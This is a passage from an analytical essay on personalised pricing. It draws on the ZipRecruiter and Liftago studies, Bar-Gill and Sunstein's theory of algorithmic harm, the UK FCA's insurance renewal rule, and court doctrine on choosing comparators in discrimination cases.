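Consumer surplus averaged $95.22 per employer at a uniform price of $327 and $71.41 with individual prices, a fall of 25%. The earlier working paper, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2017), reported a fall of 23% compared with the optimal uniform price and 47% compared with $99.

Surplus fell because the gains were small and some of the losses were large. The lowest individual price was $126, so nobody could save more than $201 a month compared with paying $327. About a quarter of the prices were above $399, and many were above $1,000. An employer quoted the median price saves $50, while one quoted $1,000 either pays $673 more or goes without.

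When ZipRecruiter capped its prices at $499, consumer surplus was only 2% lower than at $327, and the company still earned 8% more. So nearly all of the loss to customers came from prices above $499. The model's estimates are also least reliable at those prices, because no employer in the first experiment saw a price above $399. When Dubé and Misra replaced LASSO with neural networks, the estimates of surplus became less extreme, but most employers still gained and total consumer surplus still fell.

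The predicted share of employers who subscribed stayed at about 12% under personalised pricing, so by Varian's test total surplus could not rise. The company gained $7.56 per employer, and employers lost $23.81.

### Three ways of adding up

Whether to call this result good or bad for customers depends on how we combine their gains and losses. We could add up their surplus, count the losers, or give some people's surplus more weight. Dubé and Misra do the last of these with a formula that the economist Anthony Atkinson published in 1970:

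S_r = ((V₁^r + V₂^r + … + V_N^r) / N)^(1/r),

where V₁ is the first customer's surplus, and so on for all N customers. When r is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of r give more weight to customers with little surplus. At r = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at r = −1 it is the harmonic mean.

Suppose personalised pricing raises one customer's surplus from $10 to $20 and cuts another's from $200 to $140. The ordinary average falls from $105 to $80. But the geometric mean rises from about $45 to $53, and the harmonic mean from $19 to $35, because both respond strongly when the first customer's surplus doubles.

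The same thing happens at ZipRecruiter.

| Change in customers' surplus | Individual prices instead of $327 | Capped individual prices instead of $327 | Capped individual prices instead of $249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (r = 1) | −25% | −2% | −11% |
| Geometric mean (r = 0) | +1% | +17% | −1% |
| Harmonic mean (r = −1) | +39% | +49% | +15% |

The ranking of uncapped prices and the $327 baseline reverses at r = 0.06. Someone therefore has to care quite a lot about inequality to prefer personalised pricing, and even more if the baseline is $249.

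Adding up surplus ignores who has it, so a few employers with a very high willingness to pay can outweigh everyone else. Counting losers ignores the size of the losses, so a $5 saving for one customer cancels a $500 loss for another.

Weighted surplus deals with both problems, but it favours people who get little value from this particular product, and they aren't necessarily poor. A millionaire with a mild interest in an app has a small surplus, while a struggling business that badly needs to hire may have a large one. Choosing r is also a moral judgement, so we can't determine it by experiment.

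I think a regulator should ask the firm how many customers lose, how much they lose on average and how much the worst-off tenth lose, all against a stated baseline, rather than pick any one of these numbers as the measure of harm. At ZipRecruiter, this would have drawn attention to the prices above $499, which caused most of the harm and which a simple cap would have removed.

### When less data makes things worse

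Dubé and Misra tested limits on personal data as a remedy for the higher prices that such data let a company charge some people. They sorted the employers' answers into six groups and recalculated the prices for 62 combinations of them. Every combination left consumer surplus lower than it was at $327. The best one, which used only the type of employment and the number of jobs, preserved 87% of that surplus.

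But taking away data did not reliably help customers. Consumer surplus was more than $1 per employer lower when the company could use only the job category than when it could also use employment type, company type and the number of jobs. Customers were 1.4% better off when the company used all six groups than when it used only state, benefits and company type.

A small example from the paper shows how this can happen. Six customers value a product at $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6, and it costs almost nothing to make.

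| What the firm can tell | Prices | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 for everyone | $3 | $12 |
| Who values it at $1 | $1 for that customer, $4 for the rest | $3 | $13 |
| Also who belongs to the $2 and $3 pair | $1, $2 for the pair, $4 for the rest | $4 | $17 |
| Everyone's exact valuation | $1 to $6 | $0 | $21 |

A privacy rule that stopped the firm from recognising the pair in the third row would price both of them out, while one that stopped it from moving from the third row to the fourth would save customers $4. Both rules restrict data, and we could not tell which effect a rule would have without knowing the valuations.

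*Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) works out when more data always raises surplus and when it always lowers it. Suppose half of a firm's customers are sensitive to price and half are not, and new data sort them imperfectly. Two-thirds of the sensitive customers and a third of the others land in a cheaper segment, and the rest land in a more expensive one. This has three effects. Customers of the same kind now pay different prices, the price cuts go mainly to the sensitive kind, and the cuts may be larger or smaller than the increases. Surplus always rises if all three effects are positive and always falls if all three are negative, but they often conflict. More data always hurts consumers when demand curves are straight lines and every group still buys, but in general the conditions that guarantee a rise or a fall are narrow.

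Dubé and Misra warn that limits on data could backfire. Their results support this for partial limits but are much weaker evidence against a complete ban. With no personal data, the company would charge everyone $327, and customers as a group did better at that price than under any of the 62 combinations.

### Cab rides in Prague

A second study, *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025), reaches similar numbers in a very different market. It uses records from Liftago, a ride-hailing app in Prague. When someone requests a ride, nearby taxi drivers bid for the job, and the rider picks from offers with different fares and waiting times. Liftago takes 10% of the fare. The records cover 1.9 million requests between 2016 and 2018, and because the same riders appear many times, the researchers could estimate how much each one minds paying and waiting.

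They then simulated what would happen if Liftago set the fares itself. No rider paid these simulated fares. The table covers evening trips on the most common route.

| | Existing auction | Same pricing for all riders | Personalised pricing | Pricing by waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that end in a ride | 62.6% | 47.1% | 50.5% | 47.8% |
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.57 | $6.51 |
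| Riders' surplus | $1.11m | $0.74m | $0.72m | $0.75m |
| Drivers' profit | $1.09m | $0.26m | $0.29m | $0.25m |
| Platform's profit | $0.42m | $1.17m | $1.26m | $1.18m |

Personalised pricing lowers riders' surplus by just over 2% compared with uniform pricing, though 62.5% of riders gain. Against the auction that riders actually use, the loss is 35%, and fares are higher at almost every point in the distribution. As with ZipRecruiter's $327, the share who gain is measured against a modelled uniform price that the firm was not charging.

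The small average loss also combines large individual gains and losses. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* reports that surplus nearly triples for the riders most sensitive to price and waiting time, and falls by about half for the least sensitive. Unlike at ZipRecruiter, total surplus rises, by about 5% over uniform pricing, because lower fares for sensitive riders lead to more trips.

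The researchers conclude that the main threat to riders and drivers is the platform's power to set prices, whether or not it uses personal data. Their table supports this, although the simulation assumes that drivers stay on the app after losing about three-quarters of their profit from it. That assumption is plausible for Liftago, which provides a small part of most drivers' income, but less so for a dominant platform.

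The last column of the table shows what would happen if Liftago charged more for quicker pickups but ignored riders' histories. Riders would be slightly better off than under uniform pricing. But the platform's profit would rise by only 0.7%, compared with 7.8% under full personalisation, so it would have little reason to ignore the histories.

### Judging from prices and sales

Both studies use data that are now eight to eleven years old, and both needed a detailed model of demand. A regulator may have only a firm's prices and sales before and after it began to personalise. In *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) show that, with these data, a regulator can tell that consumers have lost if every new price is above the old one, and that they have gained if every new price is below it. This test settles the comparison between ZipRecruiter's uncapped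 individual prices and $99 without a demand model.

When some prices rise and others fall, the firm's choice of prices can help show whether consumers gained overall. Suppose an app with negligible costs has 100 subscribers at $10. It then divides its customers into two segments and sells to 110 people at $7 and 25 people at $12. The second segment brings in $300. If more than 30 people in it would have paid $10, the firm could have earned more by charging that segment $10, so at most 30 of the original subscribers were in it. They lose at most $2 each, or $60 in total. At least 70 original subscribers were in the cheaper segment, and they save $3 each, or at least $210 in total. Consumers as a group therefore gain at least $150.

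This reasoning assumes that demand did not change between the two periods and that the firm chose its prices to maximise revenue. The full method also assumes that the original uniform price was the most profitable one, which was not true of ZipRecruiter. It gives only the total, so the regulator still wouldn't know how the losses were divided among customers. For targeted prices and loans, *Beyond Demand Estimation* (Bian, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the randomness in an algorithm's own decisions to estimate consumer surplus without first fitting a demand model.

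### Do poorer buyers gain?

The technology industry's main argument is that personalised pricing mostly gives discounts to people with less money. CCIA's *Personalized Discounts, Public Gains* (2025) describes a hypothetical single mother whose shopping app discounts chicken breast just enough for her to afford it. A premium charged to "a high-earning professional" partly pays for the discount. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that uniform prices often price out lower-income buyers. Chamber of Progress' *Oppose HF 3408*, a trade group's letter about a Minnesota bill, warns that a ban would endanger digital coupons and loyalty rewards.

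The argument has some force, because a lower personal price can let people buy when a single price would exclude them, as it did on the simulated cab rides. Critics reply that a shopper charged the most they would pay gains nothing from buying, but real firms can't predict that maximum very well. Even using all its data, ZipRecruiter would have earned only 30% of the profit it could have made with perfect knowledge of every customer.

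There is much less evidence that *poorer* people gain. In a 2025 article, CCIA said that more than 60% of consumers "actually pay less", without giving a baseline, and described the winners as shoppers on tighter budgets, but they were businesses. The ones that gained tended to be smaller, and those advertising jobs with generous benefits were more likely to lose, but neither pattern is evidence about household income. In August 2026 CCIA correctly said that the comparison was with a single profit-maximising price, but did not mention that every individual price was higher than the $99 the company had been charging.

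Buchholz and colleagues study individuals, but group riders by their sensitivity to price and waiting time rather than by income. Liftago's riders were also fairly well off. In a survey by the platform, they earned an average of about $15 an hour, compared with about $9 for Prague as a whole.

CCIA's other evidence about income comes from airlines, electricity and Uber's surge fares, all of which it describes as dynamic pricing. It says that Uber riders from richer and poorer areas gain by similar percentages, and wrongly concludes that poorer households gain more in dollars because they take fewer trips. If the percentage is the same and poorer households spend less on rides, they gain less in dollars.

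Firms look for people who will respond to a discount, and these are not always the people who need one. A practitioner quoted in the trade magazine The Grocer describes rewarding a shop's most loyal customers to keep their business, and giving nothing to an occasional customer who will leave anyway. A pricing model may correctly predict that a low-income family with only one supermarket within reach will pay full price. Staples' online pricing had roughly this effect, because it charged more to people far from a rival's shop.

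## Check whether willingness to pay can be taken at face value

Every figure for consumer surplus so far assumes that buyers know what a product is worth to them. If an employer would pay ZipRecruiter $400 a month, Dubé and Misra's model counts the service as worth $400 a month to that employer. In *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019), the Harvard law professor Oren Bar-Gill argues that willingness to pay often includes a mistake. Two people who will each visit a gym once a month would benefit equally from joining, but if one of them expects to go every week, that person will pay more for a membership. A gym that sets prices with a model fitted to past sales will charge that person more, even if it doesn't know that the reason is a mistake.

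People also misjudge the price. In another of Bar-Gill's examples, a credit card is worth $60 a year to a customer and has a $50 annual fee and a $25 fee for each late payment. The customer takes the card because they expect never to pay late. They then pay late twice, which brings the year's cost to $100 and leaves them $40 worse off than without the card.

### Paying more than a product is worth

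Suppose a buyer would gain $10 from a product but believes the gain is $15. The seller predicts this willingness to pay fairly well and charges $14. The buyer expects to come out $1 ahead, buys, and loses $4. They would have refused if their beliefs had been accurate. The sale therefore harms them even when compared with no deal, a baseline under which no informed, voluntary purchase counts as harmful.

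If a buyer overestimates a product's true benefit v by m and pays a price p, a demand model measures the buyer's surplus as v + m − p, but the buyer gets only v − p. To correct the usual figure for consumer surplus, we have to subtract m for every buyer.

Whether the sale is wasteful as well as harmful depends on what the product costs to make. If it costs $8, the seller gains $6 and the buyer loses $4, so together they are $2 better off. If it costs $12, the seller gains only $2, so together they are $2 worse off. This weakens the usual argument that personalised pricing is efficient when it increases sales, because some of the extra sales lose buyers more than they gain sellers.

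The four customers of the phone app were willing to pay $20, $16, $11 and $8 a month, and each subscription cost the firm $4. Suppose that each customer overestimates the app's value by $5, so that it is really worth $15, $11, $6 and $3 to them.

| How the firm sets prices | Surplus customers expect | Surplus they get | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 for everyone | $4 | −$6 | $24 |
| A separate price for each person | $0 | −$20 | $39 |
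| $16 for Ana and Ben, $8 for Cara and Dan | $7 | −$13 | $32 |
| $20 for Ana, $11 for the others | $5 | −$10 | $30 |

The $16 and $8 scheme looked best for customers, but it is now worse for them than a single price because it brings in Cara and Dan, who each pay $8 for something worth $6 to one and $3 to the other. But customers lose $6 even at the single price, so banning personal prices would not remove all of the harm.

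Bar-Gill gets similar results for a monopolist that knows everyone's willingness to pay. When it sets personal prices, buyers who value the product accurately break even, but those who overestimate its value suffer a net loss. Total surplus may rise or fall, and it always falls when the overestimate is so large that the monopolist would sell too much even at a single price.

All this depends on people overestimating what they will gain from a purchase. Bar-Gill thinks they usually do, because sellers have reason to encourage overestimates and correct underestimates. He acknowledges that a rival may gain by exposing the mistake, and that households can't overspend on everything at once. A tight budget also lowers willingness to pay. Someone who would get $20 of benefit but can spare only $12 is still $8 better off at a personal price of $12.

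There is little evidence that firms deliberately look for consumers' mistakes. Bar-Gill relies largely on trade publications, one of which describes matching an offer to a consumer's "frame of mind". But the argument doesn't depend on deliberate targeting, since a firm that maximises profit will charge consumers for their mistakes even if it never identifies those mistakes.

### Bar-Gill and Sunstein's theory

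Bar-Gill has since developed the idea with Cass Sunstein, also a Harvard law professor, and the computer scientist Inbal Talgam-Cohen. Their 2023 paper, *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, defines algorithmic harm as "the exploitation of an absence of information or of behavioral biases". They start from a market in which everyone gets the same product at the same price, and ask what happens when algorithms vary either one. Real markets contain both informed, rational buyers and buyers who are not, and in a summary of the paper, Bar-Gill and colleagues conclude that variation is generally beneficial with the first kind and often harmful with the second.

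The definition covers more than prices. An algorithm that finds the people most likely to fall for a useless baldness cure harms them even if everyone pays the same for it. The book *Algorithmic Harm* (Bar-Gill and Sunstein, 2025) also applies the theory to workers, investors and voters. Its examples of bias include unrealistic optimism and a focus on the short term.

Under this definition, if Ana really values the app at $20, she suffers no algorithmic harm when she pays $20, even though she loses $4 compared with the uniform price. If she overestimates its value by $5, she does suffer algorithmic harm. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill says that charging people more because they are richer or like a product more is "not necessarily bad", and that the harm is much larger when they pay more because of a greater bias. That ranking seems right,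 but the definition is too narrow to cover all harm, because a well-informed buyer can still lose a great deal when prices are personalized.

Bar-Gill and colleagues also argue that algorithms will often reduce discrimination by race and sex in consumer markets, and that policymakers should focus more on discrimination against people who are uninformed or biased. The two kinds of discrimination can overlap, as the 2023 paper recognises, because women and people of colour may bear more than their share of the harm from the second kind.

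In the 2019 article, Bar-Gill suggested capping each buyer's price at what the product is really worth to them. For the buyer who would gain $10, the cap would be $10, which removes the $4 loss but still allows the seller to take the whole benefit. A milder version would require the seller to tell each customer what they stand to gain. For example, a gym might have to tell a renewing member that they came eleven times in the last year. The later work also proposes transparency about how algorithms operate, and limits built into the algorithms on how much worse uninformed buyers may do than informed ones.

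Most of these remedies require someone to distinguish a customer's mistakes from their tastes. A seller has little commercial reason to do so, as Bar-Gill admits, and a regulator has less data than the seller. A firm obeying a limit on the gap between informed and uninformed buyers would also have to predict which customers are confused, and it could misuse that prediction.

In *Algorithmic Harm*, a January 2026 reply to critics of their book, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) maintain that personalisation helps consumers in many ways but harms those who lack information or have biases. They discuss the drawbacks of forbidding it, whether their preferred remedies are feasible, and whether an algorithm can have an unconscious. Feasibility is the more serious problem for a regulator. The UK's rule on insurance renewals avoids much of it, because an insurer can comply without finding out what any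 customer believes.

### Customers who stay put

One person may renew an insurance policy without checking other prices because they wrongly believe that insurers reward loyalty. Another may do the same because they know cheaper deals exist but think the saving isn't worth an afternoon of searching. Only the first is making a mistake, but both will accept a higher price from their present insurer than from a new one.

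UK home and motor insurers took advantage of this by selling cheaply to new customers and raising the price at each renewal, a practice the industry calls price walking. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK insurers, published interim findings on the practice. The FCA estimated that around six million customers who did not shop around would save about £1.2 billion a year if they paid the average premium for their risk, according to Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*.

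The FCA's final study, in 2020, found that most firms used complex techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, and considered this when setting prices. Customers who paid high premiums were less likely to understand insurance products or how renewing affected their price. Some firms also made leaving harder, for example by letting people buy online but making them phone to cancel automatic renewal. So some of the apparent willingness to pay came from confusion and from obstacles that insurers had created.

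Since 1 January 2022, an insurer's renewal offer must not exceed the "equivalent new business price", which is what the insurer would charge the same person today, with the same risk and cover, if they were a new customer. Suppose someone paid £200 for home insurance five years ago and their renewal price has climbed to £320. If the insurer would now quote them £230 as a new customer because repair costs have risen, it can charge them no more than £230 to renew.

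This comparator has practical advantages over the baselines available for most personalised prices. It changes with costs, unlike the previous price. It is also usually a price that the firm offers to real people, unlike a modelled uniform price, so an insurer that inflates it will lose new business. That check is weaker for a policy that few new customers buy, so the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Q&As on the published rules* remind firms that they must not systematically discriminate by how long a customer has been with them when they work out the new customer's price. Firms might also choose a sales channel that suits them for the comparison. In one case where the customer changes product, the FCA handbook requires the insurer to assume the channel through which people most often buy it.

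Four FCA economists later examined what happened to prices, using records from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers covering 2019 to early 2024 (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*). The average prices below are not adjusted for inflation.

| | 2019–2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
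| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers fell from £95 to £49. Almost all of the fall came from higher prices for new customers, although the unchanged price for existing customers was a cut after inflation.

Before the ban, motor insurers earned a higher margin on existing customers than on new ones, even though existing customers paid slightly less. Existing customers were much cheaper to insure, partly because they had more driving experience. After the ban the price gap widened to £109, which Chan and colleagues count as a success because prices now follow risk more closely. Margins still rose with tenure in both markets, but much less steeply than before.

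To estimate how much of the change the ban caused, they needed a comparison group, but every insurer had to comply from the same day. They therefore grouped policies by insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover, and measured how steeply margins had risen with tenure in each group before the ban. They then compared later price changes in the groups where margins had risen steeply with those in groups where margins had hardly risen.

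By this method, the rules lowered the average motor premium by £6.63. That would save customers about £1.6 billion over ten years, within a range of £163 million to £3 billion. Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on home premiums. The FCA had predicted savings of £4.2 billion across the two markets. These estimates are for customers as a whole, so loyal drivers may have saved considerably more than £6.63, while people who switched every year may have lost.

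Insurers could also have responded by cutting cover. In motor insurance, Chan and colleagues found higher cover limits but also higher compulsory excesses (the part of a claim that customers must pay themselves), and they reached no firm conclusion about quality. Fairer Finance, a consumer group that rates financial products, called it "strange" that the FCA distanced itself from the idea that the rule had sped up the reduction in cover. It pointed to research showing that the number of basic "essentials" policies had tripled.

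The rule also lets insurers charge more for traits that loyal customers share, such as insensitivity to price, as long as they don't charge more for loyalty itself. Suppose an insurer adds a 5% margin for customers from comparison websites and 20% for customers who come to it directly, and the direct customers tend to stay longer. Its long-standing customers will pay higher margins on average, but each pays what a new customer arriving the same way would pay. The FCA has accepted this kind of explanation for higher margins on long-standing customers.

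### Buyers with an urgent need

A buyer can be well informed and free of bias and still be in a terrible bargaining position. Suppose a parent is locked out at midnight with a small child asleep inside, and would pay $2,000 to get in. The only locksmith on call normally charges $150 at night, but its app infers from the parent's message that they are desperate and quotes $600.

The parent misperceives nothing, so there is no algorithmic harm under Bar-Gill and Sunstein's definition. The parent also gets a consumer surplus of $1,400, far more than most purchases bring. But they are $450 worse off than they would be at the usual night rate, and many people would call the price exploitation.

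Philosophers disagree about whether willingness to pay can be taken at face value. In a 2008 article on price gouging, Matt Zwolinski argued partly that a sale which benefits the buyer can't be worse than no sale, and added that high prices bring in more supply. Juan Elegido, writing on price discrimination in 2011, argued that a service sometimes needs to charge different prices to be viable, and that a customer isn't wronged merely because someone else got a better deal.

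Mikhail Valdman took the other side in 2009, arguing that wrongful exploitation means extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. Jeremy Snyder replied to Zwolinski the same year, objecting that price gouging undermines fair access to essential goods. In 2020, Etye Steinberg criticised personalised pricing in particular, accepting that it could make people's resources more equal but arguing that it damages the equal standing of buyers and firms.

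Zwolinski's argument about supply is strongest for dynamic pricing. If the night rate rises to $250 for everyone, more locksmiths may decide to work nights. A secret $600 price for one parent may also attract competitors eventually, but it's a much weaker signal and doesn't ration scarce locksmiths among callers. Elegido's point about viability is more persuasive. If the service can't survive on $150 a job, $150 is the wrong comparison, and the firm should be able to show this from its accounts.

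Valdman's test seems the most useful for a regulator, because it requires both an excessive price and a buyer who cannot reasonably refuse. A regulator using it could condemn the $600 price without condemning every high price paid by an eager buyer. A fan desperate to see a band may pay $600 for a ticket, but could reasonably refuse and stay at home. Someone still has to decide how much is excessive, and the competitive price, which Wertheimer used as the standard of fairness, is a reasonable place to start.

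Willingness to pay depends on money as well as need, so a high personal price doesn't always mean an urgent need. A pricing model may quote a higher price to a rich person who has left a jacket in a locked office than to a locked-out parent who has only $300.

### Telling the causes apart in data

An investigator needs evidence beyond sales records to distinguish strong preference from error, inertia and need. For example, someone who would gain $15 from a product and someone who would gain $10 but expects $15 both buy at $14 and refuse at $16.

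One way to check whether willingness to pay reflects a mistake is to look at what customers do afterwards. In 2006 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier reported that members of US health clubs who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. This isn't conclusive, because some people may choose a flat fee to make themselves go. Low use is even weaker evidence of a mistake for insurance, since someone who never claims wasn't necessarily wrong to buy it.

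An experiment can give a more direct answer. A gym could show half its potential members, chosen at random, how often people like them actually attend, and vary the price at random in both halves. If average willingness to pay is $50 without the information and $38 with it, then about $12 of the $50 came from a mistake that the information corrected. The mistake may account for more than $12, since many people ignore such notices. The method is also of little use for products like perfume or concert tickets, whose benefit only the buyer can judge.

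To test for inertia, an investigator can compare people who must make a fresh choice with similar people who can keep what they have. The economist Benjamin Handel did this in a 2013 study of health insurance at a large US employer. Many existing staff stayed in a plan that had become worse than the alternatives, while new staff were much less likely to choose it. Sending reminders to shop around to randomly chosen customers can provide similar evidence. Comparing new and existing customers fails if the two groups differ in other ways. They do in insurance, where the most price-sensitive customers leave and those who remain may really prefer the company.

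Need is easier to see in the circumstances of a sale than in demand, because acceptance rates that barely fall as the price rises could mean either that buyers are desperate or that they love the product. The investigator should look at how soon the buyer needs the product, which other sellers could supply it in time, and what happens if the buyer goes without. They can then refit the firm's model without the inputs that reveal urgency. If the locksmith's quote falls from $600 to $150, urgency explains the difference. This test can miss the effect of urgency if another input, such as the time of the request, also reveals it, and can overstate the effect if urgent jobs cost more to do.

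Any willingness to pay that these tests leave unexplained may still include mistakes that nobody thought to test for, as well as preference. The tests also work mainly for groups. The gym's experiment could show that mistakes add $12 to the average person's willingness to pay, but not whether a particular member is mistaken by $40 or not at all. A personalised price cap would need the individual figure, whereas the UK insurance rule needs only the price the same person would be quoted as a new customer.

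## Choose the comparator: worse treated than whom?

The UK insurance rule requires firms to compare a customer with the same person buying for the first time. Most prices have no such rule, so a customer who complains that a firm treated them worse than others has to say which others, and that choice often decides the case. Courts have dealt with this question for decades, mostly in employment disputes.

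### How courts choose

Under section 13 of the Equality Act 2010, *Direct discrimination*, a firm in Great Britain directly discriminates if, because of a protected characteristic, it treats someone less favourably than it "treats or would treat others". Section 23, *Comparison by reference to circumstances*, requires "no material difference" between the circumstances of the two cases. The words "would treat" allow a hypothetical comparator, an imagined person in the same position but without the characteristic. A woman who pays £300 for a boiler repair doesn't have to find a man with the same boiler if she can persuade the court that a man in her position would have paid less.

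It is harder to say which differences are material. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003). Shamoon, a chief inspector in the Northern Ireland police, lost responsibility for staff appraisals after complaints about how she did them, while two male chief inspectors, about whom nobody had complained, kept theirs. Lord Nicholls, one of the judges, pointed out that we can't tell whether the complaints were a material difference until we know why she lost the work. If the complaints were the reason, the right comparator is a man who had attracted similar ones. If they had nothing to do with it, the two men were good comparators. He suggested that tribunals could often avoid arguing about comparators by first asking why the employer acted. Shamoon lost, and Personnel Today's *Lords set the standard for sex discrimination claims*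 (2003) concluded from the case that claimants need an appropriate comparator, real or hypothetical.

An imperfect match can still be useful as evidence, though the evidence gets weaker as the differences grow. *Direct discrimination claims* (Bowen, 2025), written by a barrister, describes the case of Bindu Parmar, a social work manager of Indian origin whose director started a disciplinary investigation against her. When white colleagues faced complaints of similar or worse conduct, the director had offered mediation or dealt with them informally. None of these colleagues matched Parmar exactly, but in 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld her win. It accepted them as "evidential" comparators, people whose treatment helps a tribunal work out how the employer would have treated a true match.

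EU law also allows a hypothetical comparator. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains that the EU's race directive covers someone treated less favourably than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), the EU directives don't clearly state how to form the comparison group, so courts are left to argue over, for example, whether part-time workers are comparable with full-time ones.

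American courts more often look for a real person. Someone without direct evidence of discrimination usually tries to show that the employer treated a "similarly situated" colleague better. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), a black police officer with a heart condition lost her job after her doctor advised against training in which she would receive an electric shock. She pointed to two white officers who had failed fitness tests and were given 90 days to fix the problem. A federal appeals court held that comparators must be similar "in all material respects", and that these two were not, partly because the department had applied different policies to them than to her. Claimants in that court can also rely on a "convincing mosaic" of other evidence.

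Some British rules also require a real comparator, including most equal pay law and the rules protecting part-time workers. In the UK Supreme Court's *Augustine v Data Cars Limited* (2026), a part-time minicab driver challenged a flat fee of £148 a week for using the firm's booking system. He worked about 35 hours a week, so he paid £4.25 an hour. His comparator worked more than 90 hours and paid less than £1.65. The employment tribunal decided that this was not less favourable treatment, but its reasons were rejected on the first appeal. The Supreme Court considered whether his part-time status had to be the only reason for the treatment. A uniform price can therefore be unequal, depending on whether we compare it per week or per hour.

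### Whether the law needs comparators

In her 2011 article "Discrimination by Comparison", the American law professor Suzanne Goldberg argued that courts had turned comparators from useful evidence into something close to a requirement. Few people have a closely matched coworker, especially in small firms or unusual jobs, so many claims fail before anyone examines why the employer acted. Goldberg pointed out that American courts already decide harassment and stereotyping cases without a comparator. In 1989, for example, the Supreme Court accepted partners' remarks as evidence of why Price Waterhouse had not promoted Ann Hopkins, including one partner's advice to walk and dress more femininely.

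Canada's Supreme Court took a similar view the same year, in *Withler v. Canada*. Its earlier decisions had required a "mirror" group, people who matched the claimant in every relevant way except the protected one. The court now thought this could become a search for sameness, and that the choice of group largely decided the result. Canadian judges instead ask whether a law draws a distinction on a protected ground, and whether that distinction is discriminatory in its full context. The widows who brought the case still lost, even though their death benefits were reduced by 10% for each year their husbands had lived past a set age, because the court found that the whole package, including their pensions, was reasonably matched to people's needs at different ages.

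A year later the same court decided the case of Jeffrey Moore, a boy with severe dyslexia who had lost specialist teaching when his school district cut its budget. The court refused to compare him only with other children who had special needs, because a district could then close all its special programmes without being found to discriminate.

European judges gave up the comparator for pregnancy much earlier. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even if no man applied for the job. In *Webb* (1994) it refused to compare a pregnant employee with a man who was off sick. British law now covers "unfavourable" treatment because of pregnancy or maternity without requiring a comparison, as the workplace advice service Acas explains.

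British disability law changed after a court's choice of comparator weakened its protection. In 2008 the House of Lords considered the case of Courtney Malcolm, a council tenant with schizophrenia who faced eviction for subletting his flat. He argued that his illness had led him to sublet. Most of the judges compared him with a tenant who had sublet but was not ill. The council would have evicted that tenant too, so Malcolm's claim failed. On that approach, almost anyone whose disability led them to break a rule would lose. Parliament responded with section 15 of the Equality Act, which covers unfavourable treatment because of something arising from a disability and lets the defendant try to justify it. The official notes to the section, which the UK Supreme Court has quoted, give the loss of protection after Malcolm's case as the reason for it.

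A test without a comparator still needs a baseline for judging whether treatment is unfavourable. In the UK Supreme Court case *Williams v The Trustees of Swansea University Pension & Assurance Scheme* (2018), a man had cut his hours because of his disabilities and then retired at 38 on an ill-health pension. His employer's scheme calculated part of the pension from his part-time salary, which he thought was unfavourable. The court disagreed because without his disabilities he would not have received a pension at that age at all, which in effect made "no deal" the baseline.

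There are good reasons to keep comparators. Equality is a relation between people, so a firm that overcharges everyone by the same amount isn't discriminating, though it may be doing something wrong. The majority in *Lewis* also worried that loose comparisons would leave judges second-guessing ordinary business decisions. In pricing cases, a comparator's price shows how much the complainant lost, which evidence of a bad motive does not. Most of the critics' examples involve courts demanding too close a match, or requiring the comparator to share the very thing that caused the complaint. These examples are better reasons to choose comparators more carefully than to do without them.

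### When every profile is different

Twenty yes-or-no facts about a customer make more than a million possible profiles. Esposito and Grochowski (2025), in *Algorithmic Price Personalization*, expect firms to sort their customers into ever smaller clusters, which would make exact matches rarer. On Lord Nicholls's reasoning, though, a comparator need not match in every respect, because a difference is material only if it helps to explain the treatment. If a shop's software ignores the time of day, it doesn't matter that one customer shopped at noon and another at midnight. Near matches can also serve as evidential comparators, as Parmar's colleagues did.

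A hypothetical comparator is much easier to construct when a model sets the price. A tribunal has to infer how a manager would have treated an imaginary employee, but an auditor with access to a model that uses sex as an input can enter the complainant's profile, change "female" to "male" and read off the new price. This answers much of Goldberg's complaint that comparators are scarce. Shoppers can occasionally run a similar test without access to the model. *The Limits of Online Price Discrimination in Europe* (Sears, 2020) recounts that in 2000 returning Amazon customers could get a lower price for DVDs by deleting their browser's cookies, which made them look like new customers. Amazon said that the discounts were random.

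Most customers, though, never learn there is anything to compare. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an online bookshop that sets prices by location and, as a result, charges people in mainly Roma streets 20% more on average. A customer there sees only their own price. Even if they found out that a friend across town had paid less, they wouldn't know that Roma customers pay more in general. EU law moves the burden of proof to the firm once a customer produces facts that suggest discrimination. Those facts can include statistics, but the customer has no easy way to get them for other people's prices.

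Courts can penalise secrecy to some extent. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn who got the job, but that a court could hold the employer's refusal to disclose any information against the employer. The tribunal in Parmar's case did this when the council held back relevant records. These rules help someone who has already gone to court. A shopper who sees only a normal-looking price has no reason to sue, so a regulator or consumer group usually has to make the comparison first.

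### Willingness to pay as a material difference

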